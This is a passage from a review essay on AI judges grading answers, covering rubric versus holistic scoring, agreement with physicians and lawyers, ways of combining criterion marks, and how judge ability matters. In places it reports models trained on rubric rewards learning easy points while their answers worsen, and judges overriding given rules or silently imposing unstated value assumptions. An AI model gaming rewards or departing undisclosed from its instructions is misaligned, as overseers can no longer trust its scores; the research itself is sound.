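When the judge had criteria, it assessed each one separately and a program added up the points. Each question had a good answer from a physician and a bad one from an AI model, and the researchers counted how often the judge scored the good answer higher. Judges of several sizes, all from the Qwen family, did best with question-specific criteria, but shared criteria also beat having no rubric. The more general the criteria were, the more often both answers met them, which produced many ties.

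This result is clearer evidence for rubrics over holistic scoring than JudgmentBench is for comparisons over rubrics, because the judge saw one answer at a time throughout. But the bad answers made the test easy for specific rubrics. To produce them, Dhole and Agichtein gave a model the question along with criteria for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those criteria. Such an answer might give sound general advice but miss what this patient needed to hear, so it would almost by definition score badly on a rubric that lists those points. In ordinary use, a weak answer is more likely to address the right question and get part of it wrong.

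One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians' criteria include advising her to work with the staff to arrange transport and telling her what to do if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. A criterion such as "communicates clearly" would not distinguish an answer with that advice from one without it.

The physicians' criteria contained knowledge that a model did not easily reproduce. Dhole and Agichtein asked Qwen3-14B to write its own rubric for each question, then had a judge score the same answers once with the model's rubric and once with the physicians'. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43, rising to 0.55 when the model first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions. For the woman in labour, the model's unaided rubric called for an urgent transfer but left out much of the practical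 detail. Even if an AI judge applies a weak rubric perfectly, its scores will differ from an expert's.

### Do AI judges apply criteria as experts do?

HealthBench also lets researchers compare an AI judge with physicians on individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians on each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

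The usual measure of agreement here is macro F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "met" and "not met". For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agreed with, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge matched. Both are defined the same way for "not met". F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of the two verdicts' F1 scores. Physicians in this data said "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would match them on 77% of decisions. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of about 0.44.

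On this task, the AI judges agree with a physician about as well as another physician does. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench judge, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, checked only 52 of the original English cases and found that the physicians scored 0.728 and the AI judges 0.667 to 0.674.

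Results in law are similar. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the AI judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criterion decisions, with an average kappa of 0.589. That is close to the kappa of 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts in PRBench.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a common mistake in these comparisons. Researchers compare an AI judge with the average of several people but compare the people only with one another. Averaging removes much of the individual noise, so the judge gets an easier target. In that study, the mistake made the judges look better than people on a rubric about how well a task was done, but the advantage disappeared once both were compared with the same target. The judges still came fairly close to the level of agreement among people on that rubric, whose criteria were easier to verify, but fell much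 further short on two subjective rubrics.

The effect can be large. In the Japanese data, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final labels that settled their disagreements. The HealthBench figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemma don't have this problem, because the researchers compared the judge with each physician individually.

Clearer criteria would probably not remove much of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases,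 and none of their measures could predict it.

Two AI judges that agree with physicians to a similar degree can still score the same model differently. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma scored one model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on one part of HealthBench, but higher on two others. The researchers therefore compare models only when the same judge has graded them.

More fundamentally, agreement on each criterion does not show that the total score measures quality. The lawyers in JudgmentBench applied the rubrics themselves, and their scores correlated at only 0.150 with the intended order, so an AI judge that copied all their decisions would have done no better.

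### Essays with one grade or several

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open-weight models with human markers on nearly 40,000 essays. In one collection, ASAP 2.0, the markers gave each essay a single grade from 1 to 6. In the other two, they marked separate traits, such as grammar and organization.

The models worked from one of two prompts. The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of any traits, and the long one added the full description of what each score means. The table shows how closely the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the human marks, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa:

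| Essays | What the markers graded | Short prompt | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall grade | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |

The model agreed best with people when it gave one overall grade, but this does not show that holistic grading is better, because the collections also differ in their students, scales and markers. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school pupils, while the other two contain essays by people learning English. A fair test would have markers and models grade the same essays both ways.

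Comparing results across each row is more informative because the essays stay the same. Describing the score levels helped when the model gave a single grade, but mostly hurt when it marked several traits. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many traits interfere with one another. Asking about one trait at a time might avoid this, but they did not try it.

Much of the poor agreement on traits came from the model's harsh marking. With the short prompt, it marked grammar on ELLIPSE about one point too low on a five-point scale, and its kappa for grammar was only 0.20. For cohesion, which it marked just 0.12 points too low on average, kappa was 0.57. Calibrating the scores against human marks, as RULERS does, can correct a constant error of this kind. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the bias, although measuring it accurately would take more. The human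 markers may also have made allowances for language learners, which the prompts never mentioned.

The human grades are also an imperfect standard. On ASAP 2.0, they correlated at 0.71 with essay length, compared with 0.47 for the model's grades. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model followed the rubric more closely, while people confused length with quality. But better writers may simply write more, in which case the model missed real differences in quality. The study has no third measure of quality to decide between these explanations.

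### How the results could fit together

JudgmentBench and the RubricRAG test seem to conflict because they compared different things. In JudgmentBench, choosing between two answers without a rubric beat scoring one answer with a rubric. In the RubricRAG test, scoring one answer with a rubric beat scoring one answer without it. Both results would hold if comparing answers side by side helps a great deal and a rubric helps when a judge sees only one answer. The ASAP 2.0 result fits this explanation, since descriptions of the score levels improved a single overall grade. If the explanation is right, the best method may be to have the judge compare two answers using a specific rubric, which neither study tried.

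Another possible explanation lies in the answers themselves. The bad medical answers lacked content that a physician could list in advance. The weaker legal answers came from the same documents as the better ones, and differed in qualities such as depth and nuance that are harder to turn into yes-or-no criteria. This is roughly Sadler's distinction, which depends on whether a list of criteria can fully capture the quality of a piece of work. The distinction also applies within a single task, since a legal memo may need both a correct filing deadline and a persuasive argument.

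Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. In the first, lawyers would compare pairs with the rubric and score single answers without it, the two conditions missing from JudgmentBench. Yang and colleagues have published the tasks and annotations, so other researchers could add these conditions. The second would replace the prompted quality levels with answers from different AI systems. Lawyers would plant errors in some of these answers, and others would differ only in how well they argue. If the better method depends on the kind of answer, rubrics should do better on the planted errors and holistic comparison on the arguments.

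## Should a formula or the judge combine the separate marks?

Formulas have a stronger record than judges where a later event, such as a student's grades or a patient's survival, can show which was right. Most of the legal and medical answers that AI judges grade have no such check, and for these, choosing the weights is a decision about values. In two experiments, however, AI models trained on one overall score from a judge that had read the rubric were better than models trained on a weighted sum of separate marks.

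### When the marks do not settle the winner

Suppose a rubric for medical advice has three criteria: safety, completeness and concision. Answer A meets only the first, answer B meets only the other two, and every judge agrees on all six marks. The winner still depends on the weights:

| Weights for safety, completeness and concision | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
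| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | B |
| None stated | – | – | Neither |

A wins whenever safety weighs more than the other two criteria put together. Without weights, the marks don't favor either answer. The most cautious approach is the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Answers with identical marks are equal, and if each answer is better on some criterion, the pair stays undecided.

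A judge may name a winner even when the rubric does not determine one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for giving a strict verdict without declaring the extra assumption it needs. A judge that wrote "A wins because safety matters most" would also be adding an assumption, but readers could see it and object.

### How often judges fill the gap

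To measure this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as saying which of two numbers is larger. It has five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the first test, the judges saw only a list of which answer had won each criterion, not the answers themselves. They were told to apply the strict Pareto rule and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

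Six open-weight models, tested without extended reasoning, were all correct on every one of the 2,855 pairs that contained no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs in which each answer had won at least one criterion, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels of the two answers. The 577 choices that stayed the same all favoured the answer that had won more criteria, so they matched the majority vote that the instructions had banned.

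Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models that used it broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But most rubrics contain no rule for conflicts, so Pan and colleagues also tested what a stronger judge does without one. They gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its instructions, it named no winners. Without the rule, it could still answer that the result was undetermined, but it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400, it did not state the assumption behind its choice.

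GPT-6.1-sol also seemed to count criteria. It named a winner in 5% of judgments where each answer had won one criterion, 66% where the count was two to one and 96% where it was four to one. When one answer was ahead and the judge named a winner, it always chose that answer. A judge with this habit would choose B in the medical example if it named a winner, though TradeoffBench contains nothing as serious as a patient's safety.

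On real chatbot answers, the same judge stated its assumption more often, in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite a conflict.

### Do people settle conflicts by counting?

Pan and colleagues also tested rules for combining marks on HUMAINE, a dataset with no AI judge. People compared two chatbots on task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust and safety, and then named an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78% of the 30,425 comparisons. Where the person had also named a winner, the rule's choice differed from theirs 0.9% of the time.

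The researchers then allowed each quality any weight between 0.20 and 0.40, and named a winner only if every permitted set of weights gave the same one. This decided another 756 comparisons, in all of which one chatbot had won three qualities and lost one. Disagreement on these was 3.9%. Their totals for equal weights extend the pattern to closer cases:

| How the four qualities divided | Comparisons | Equal weights disagreed with the person's overall choice |
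|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,222 | 13.1% |

Counting therefore gives a fair guess at what people want from a chatbot, even in the closest of these cases, but it was less reliable on safety. In the three-against-one conflicts, people sided with the single quality 6.2% of the time when it was trust and safety, and 2.8% of the time when it was one of the others. Each figure rests on only 14 disagreements, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

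Who gives the marks can matter far more than the rule that combines them. In another dataset, MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The Pareto rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when Pan and colleagues applied it to that person's own marks, and in 28.8% when they applied it to the average marks of the other three people.

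The low figure for people's own marks may make the rule look better than it is, because the people in both datasets may have adjusted their separate marks to fit an overall verdict, as Sadler's colleagues did.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses "explicit aggregation" to mean combining checklist marks in a weighted sum, and "implicit aggregation" to mean giving the judge a rubric and having it return one overall score.

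A weighted sum lets strong marks on minor criteria make up for failure on a vital one. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents. Under the researchers' weights, the rubric's seven criteria are worth 5.3 points in total, of which the dose is worth 1.0.

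Suppose one answer recommends 500 milliequivalents but meets every other criterion, so it scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. A second answer gives the right dose but leaves out the arithmetic, the patient's details and an optional comment, so it scores 3.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.68. The formula ranks the first answer higher, even though its dose is more than three times the recommended one. A judge using implicit aggregation could treat the wrong dose as decisive, but it doesn't have to.

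Gunjal and colleagues used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The researchers concluded that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, implicit aggregation raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 50% to 53.5%.

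The science test has an answer key, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the gain there. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that model's grading preferences. Explicit aggregation with the same generic criteria for every question did worse than the question-specific rubrics.

A second experiment compared the kinds of guidance that a training judge can receive. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench questions that the researchers kept out of training:

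| What the training judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last three rows all use implicit aggregation. A reference answer alone produced 7.8 points of the 12-point gain, which fits Lin's finding that judges agreed much better when they had an official answer. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, and using both did better than either alone.

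### Changing only how the marks combine

Gunjal and colleagues' two methods differ in how the judge works as well as in the arithmetic, because one judge marks each criterion separately and the other reads the whole list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds a third method that helps to separate these effects. It trained models on medical rubrics with identical criteria, combined in three ways: a weighted sum, a single overall score, and a method that sorted the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

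The study measured two things. Coverage is the score on criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for this patient. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
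| Groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall score beat the weighted sum on both measures, and a reweighted sum still reached only 25.3 on appropriateness. In a variant of the paper's own method, which rewrites each group as a single requirement, partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. None of the better methods awarded points for a criterion by itself.

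Every trained model in the table still did much worse on appropriateness than the untrained one. Switching from the sum to one overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, so most of the loss had other causes. In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor giving one overall score recovered more than 3.2 points. The paper suggests that science criteria often require a full derivation, and that a judge struggles to check many such criteria at once.

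Both studies measured the performance of the trained models, not the accuracy of the marks on a fixed set of answers. A model can learn during training which points are easy to earn, so training exposes the weakness of adding up marks more than ordinary grading would. The results are therefore good evidence for using implicit aggregation in training, at least in medicine, but weaker evidence for using it in a benchmark.

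### Formulas against human experts

Psychologists have studied the same choice with human judges since the 1920s, and their results favour formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula, given the same facts about a person, better predicts what that person will do. He separated the kind of data from the way of combining it. An expert's impression of a patient could go into the formula as one more number, so the question was only whether the expert or the formula should combine the data.

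The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a gap like 60% correct versus 50%. In most studies the experts had more information than the formula, which makes their record look worse.

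Some of the formulas were very simple. For a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success on parole but much less accurate at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

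Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula does not need good weights to beat human judges. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and what happened. The fitted weights came from a statistical analysis of some cases, which Dawes then tested on others:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
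|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges were clinical psychologists in the first row, other graduate students in the next two and an admissions committee in the last. The committee's figure is shaky because Dawes had comparable ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

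Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at deciding what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining their observations. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

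For AI grading, this suggests that the judge should mark each criterion and a formula should combine the marks. The training experiments suggest that the judge should combine them instead, perhaps because a model in training changes its answers to suit the reward. The people in Meehl's studies had no chance to adapt to the formula, since a student, for example, cannot change old grades to suit an admissions equation.

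### When weights matter

Dawes also explained why crude weights often work. If two criteria are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. Most reasonable weights therefore put cases in a similar order. Gunjal and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the importance labels from their rubrics. The trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

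But Dawes warned that this holds only if the criteria are not negatively correlated. If the correlation between them is −0.5, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Completeness and concision may well conflict in this way, because each extra point an answer covers makes it longer. Rubric writers therefore need to take more care over weights when criteria compete than when good answers tend to be good at everything.

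Equal weights also need comparable scales. Dawes considered it nonsensical to add a test score in the hundreds to a grade average below 4 without first adjusting both to the same spread. An AI judge that gives graded marks can have the same problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally even when the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. For example, if a judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion but only 0.6 or 0.4 on another, meeting the first raises the total four times as much. Yes-or-no marks avoid this because meeting any criterion then raises the total by the same amount.

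### When there is no outcome to predict

Meehl and Dawes could say which method was better because they could check each one against later outcomes, such as parole violations, college grades, bankruptcies and patients' responses to electroshock therapy. Some outcomes were opinions, such as professors' ratings, but they were independent of the methods being compared. A legal memo or a piece of health advice rarely has such an outcome, so Yang and colleagues had to create their own levels of quality to test the lawyers.

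Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists the conditions behind Meehl's result. The question must have a small set of possible answers, the data must be machine-readable, and the evaluator must judge each method by its average success. Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition under those conditions, because following past averages is the best way to score well on average. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

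This can be even more circular in grading. If the evaluator defines quality as the weighted sum, no holistic judge can beat that sum. Fitting the formula to human scores, as RULERS does, avoids the circularity, but the formula then predicts those people's opinions.

Dawes thought formulas were worth using even without a measurable outcome, citing a dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s. Policymakers cared about whether a bullet would stop an attacker, how badly it would injure the person hit, and how much it would endanger bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three ratings equally. The bullet that scored highest was better than the existing one on every rating, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

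The strict Pareto rule was enough to show that the new bullet was better than the old one. Weights were needed only to choose among the best candidates. Dawes noted that eight bullets had no rival that matched or beat them on both stopping power and harm, and that any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. Equal weights determined which one was picked, but the ballistics ratings could not show that it was the right choice. The owners of an AI benchmark can likewise agree on weights and publish them before grading starts, so that others can object to the trade-offs even if no later event can prove the weights wrong.

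## How capable must a judge be before discretion helps?

Researchers have not found a level of ability above which an AI judge does better without rules. Meckel and Naumann thought free rulings suited the General Staff's trained umpires better than the umpires of an ordinary regiment, which implies that weaker judges should gain the most from rules. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because applying a rule also takes skill. The best AI models now check single criteria about as accurately as people do, but one small, older model did little better than guessing.

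"Capable" covers three skills. A judge has to know the subject well enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It also has to follow the rubric, even if it would have written a different one, and notice when the rubric does not fit the work. Researchers have measured the first two skills but have only indirect evidence on the third, which matters most for discretion.

### How well judges apply a single rule

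*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 checks. In each check, the judge decides whether a piece of AI work meets one criterion. Most of the checks (1,615) concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 concern full records of AI agents writing software, which include the agents' commands and their results and average 49,400 tokens. One coding criterion requires the agent to read a file before editing it. Two groups of people independently labelled every check. They agreed on 90.4% and settled the rest by returning to the evidence.

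The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the work met and on criteria that it failed. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore score 50%, the same as guessing, even though the agents met 83% of the coding criteria. These are the results for five of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
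| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the final labels came from the same people's marks. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B differ in skill despite their similar size, so size alone is a poor guide. Qwen was 6.6 points behind the best judge on reports but 17.8 behind on coding records, where the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across dozens of steps. A small judge may be good enough for short answers but unsuitable for long ones. On PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues found that the small model o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as GPT-4.1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, with a kappa of 0.535.

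Peng and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. Some judges passed work that met only part of a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion did not contain. One rule required the agent to address the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that had used English, because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but the judge had not been given discretion to override the rule.

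The three strongest judges rarely made the same mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. A panel of different models might therefore catch many of these errors, though Peng and colleagues did not test one.

### Do weaker judges gain more from strict instructions?

On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues tried two changes to the judge's instructions. The strict version told the judge to pass only work that met the criterion explicitly and completely. The flexible version told it to accept anything equivalent in meaning. The table shows how many points each version added or removed on coding records, with the strongest judge first:

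| Judge | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

Strict instructions helped the three weakest judges and hurt the three strongest, as we would expect from the Prussian argument. Peng and colleagues conclude only that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. That explanation fits the results less well, because Kimi K2.6's result also changed by 9.2 points.

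The pattern may not be real. The sample had only about 170 coding checks, perhaps 30 of them failures, so changing a single verdict on a failure could move a judge's score by nearly two points. The pattern didn't appear on the research reports, and other experiments don't show it either. In RubricRAG, Qwen judges of several sizes all did best with the most specific criteria. In JudgmentBench, switching from rubric scores to free comparisons improved agreement with the lawyers' rankings more for GPT-5.4-mini than for the larger GPT-5.4.

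Giving a judge more rules at once can also overload it. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding criteria in one request, every judge did worse than when given one at a time, often by more than ten points.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only where the judge is usually right. If each vote is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Three votes raise an accuracy of 80% to about 90%, but lower an accuracy of 30% to about 22%. On coding records, five votes raised the scores of five of the six judges by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and further votes added little. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and voting made those errors more likely.

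### Judging problems the judge cannot solve

A judge with no rubric has to rely on its own knowledge. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to difficult questions in mathematics, coding, logic and academic subjects. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so style gave few clues about which was right. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a mistake.

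With a plain prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 50.9% of pairs, and in 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer. The best judge, o3-mini, which reasons at length before replying, reached 80.9%.

Tan and colleagues then had four of the models solve the problems themselves. Overall, each model was about as accurate at judging answers as at solving problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. All four were better at judging math answers than at solving math problems, but worse at judging code than at writing it. These totals do not show whether a model misjudged pairs from the same problems it failed to solve.

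The best current models have almost mastered this test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o and 64.5% for the small model Qwen 3 8B. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2024 ones, because a judge in this study needed only one correct verdict per pair.

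A high score on problems from 2024 does not show that a judge can grade work at the limit of its own ability. Tan and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time. When they built a second set the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A set built this way from the answers of today's best models would probably be harder for those models too.

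A judge's ability matters less when the standard is human preference. On MT-Bench, where judges try to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, Norman and colleagues found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 for all 21 judges, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. This may be partly because people's preferences differ, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

### What a reference answer changes

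A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested this on plans in which an AI agent chooses software tools, fills in their settings and puts them in order. Six judges graded each plan with and without the correct sequence, and the researchers measured how close the judges' marks came to those of a program that had the correct sequence. The researchers made some requests harder by wording them more vaguely, without changing the correct plan.

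On the hardest requests, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% without seeing the correct sequence, regardless of their size. A stronger model could not reliably work out what a vague request had left unsaid. Seeing the correct sequence lowered the scores of two frontier judges, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on it too much. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open model, was the closest to the program when judges saw the correct sequence. Separate written instructions for each quality raised agreement by up to 6.5 points for one judge grading one system, but they had a smaller effect in a second pairing, where they lowered agreement on hard requests.

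Access to the right material can outweigh a large difference in ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) covers judges that look for claims in an answer that the source document does not support. On one dataset, the best judge without the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst judge with it had 0.775. The task favours this result because a judge cannot check an answer against a document it has not seen. Still, paying for a stronger judge but leaving out the source is likely to waste money.

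Reference answers also introduce errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges with only a reference mark down correct answers that it omits. Averaging several judges does not correct an error they all share.

A judge may also ignore a reference answer that conflicts with what it already believes, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports happened often. Knowing the subject can therefore make a judge less likely to follow the rubric, because a judge that knows nothing about a question has no reason to overrule the reference answer.

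### When judges write their own criteria

A judge can also write the rubric itself. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes GER-Eval, a test in which five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text and then scored the texts. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. They typically wrote five to eight criteria for each kind of text, and many of these criteria matched ones that people had used.

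Scoring was harder for them. For comparison, the models also applied the human criteria, and the table shows the range of their rank correlations with human scores when they saw no sample scores:

| Text | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Casual dialogue | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Biomedical summaries | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The models' own criteria did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's list for biomedical summaries included accuracy, coverage and use of terminology. When the models scored summaries on those three criteria, the intraclass correlations among the models were 0.16, 0.06 and 0.00 respectively. The models applied a reasonable rubric differently, perhaps because they lacked the medical knowledge. The length of the articles may also have contributed, and agreement would look low if the summaries were all of similar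 quality.

When Siro and colleagues added sample scores to the prompt, 69% of scores stayed the same under the models' own criteria and 71% under the human criteria, averaged over all the models and texts. These figures give little support to their conclusion that models apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones.

### Noticing that the rubric does not fit

RuVerBench cannot test this skill, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective or ambiguous. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In that study, five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all of them on qualities such as faithfulness, correctness and coherence, and trained people rated 60 of them.

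One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The human raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not stated the feeling outright. In another case, a model inferred from "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" that the speaker was describing long experience as an educator. The judge gave this full marks, while the human raters gave it 2.22.

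The judge was applying a rule against unsupported claims to a task that consists of inferring implied meaning. Han and colleagues gave the human raters a different rubric, which explicitly rewarded capturing that meaning. The judge might have done better with that rubric, so the gap may come from the choice of criteria rather than a lack of judgment. The human ratings also varied, and a single rater's reliability was only about 0.5.

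The judge's ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily be chance with so few models. Both rankings put the same two models at the bottom. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to screen out weak models and having people choose among the better ones. One of the bottom two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, a fault that takes little insight to spot.

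A direct test of this third skill would give judges a sound rubric for some pieces of work and a faulty one for others, then count how often they departed from each. *Judging Against the Reference* runs something close to half of this test, but it counts every departure as a failure because the judge's job there is to obey. A judge fit for discretion would depart often from the faulty rubrics and rarely from the sound ones. If the Prussian officers were right, the gap between those two rates should grow with the judge's ability.

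## Which kind of judgment is faster and cheaper?

Giving one overall verdict is usually faster and cheaper than completing a rubric, for both people and large language models. But the difference is smaller than the number of steps suggests, and it nearly disappears with small models built only to choose among listed answers. Meckel complained that Kriegsspiel's tables slowed the game and added little realism. A machine removes most of the delay, but somebody still has to write the rules, and applying them faster does not make the results more realistic.

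### Writing a rule and applying it

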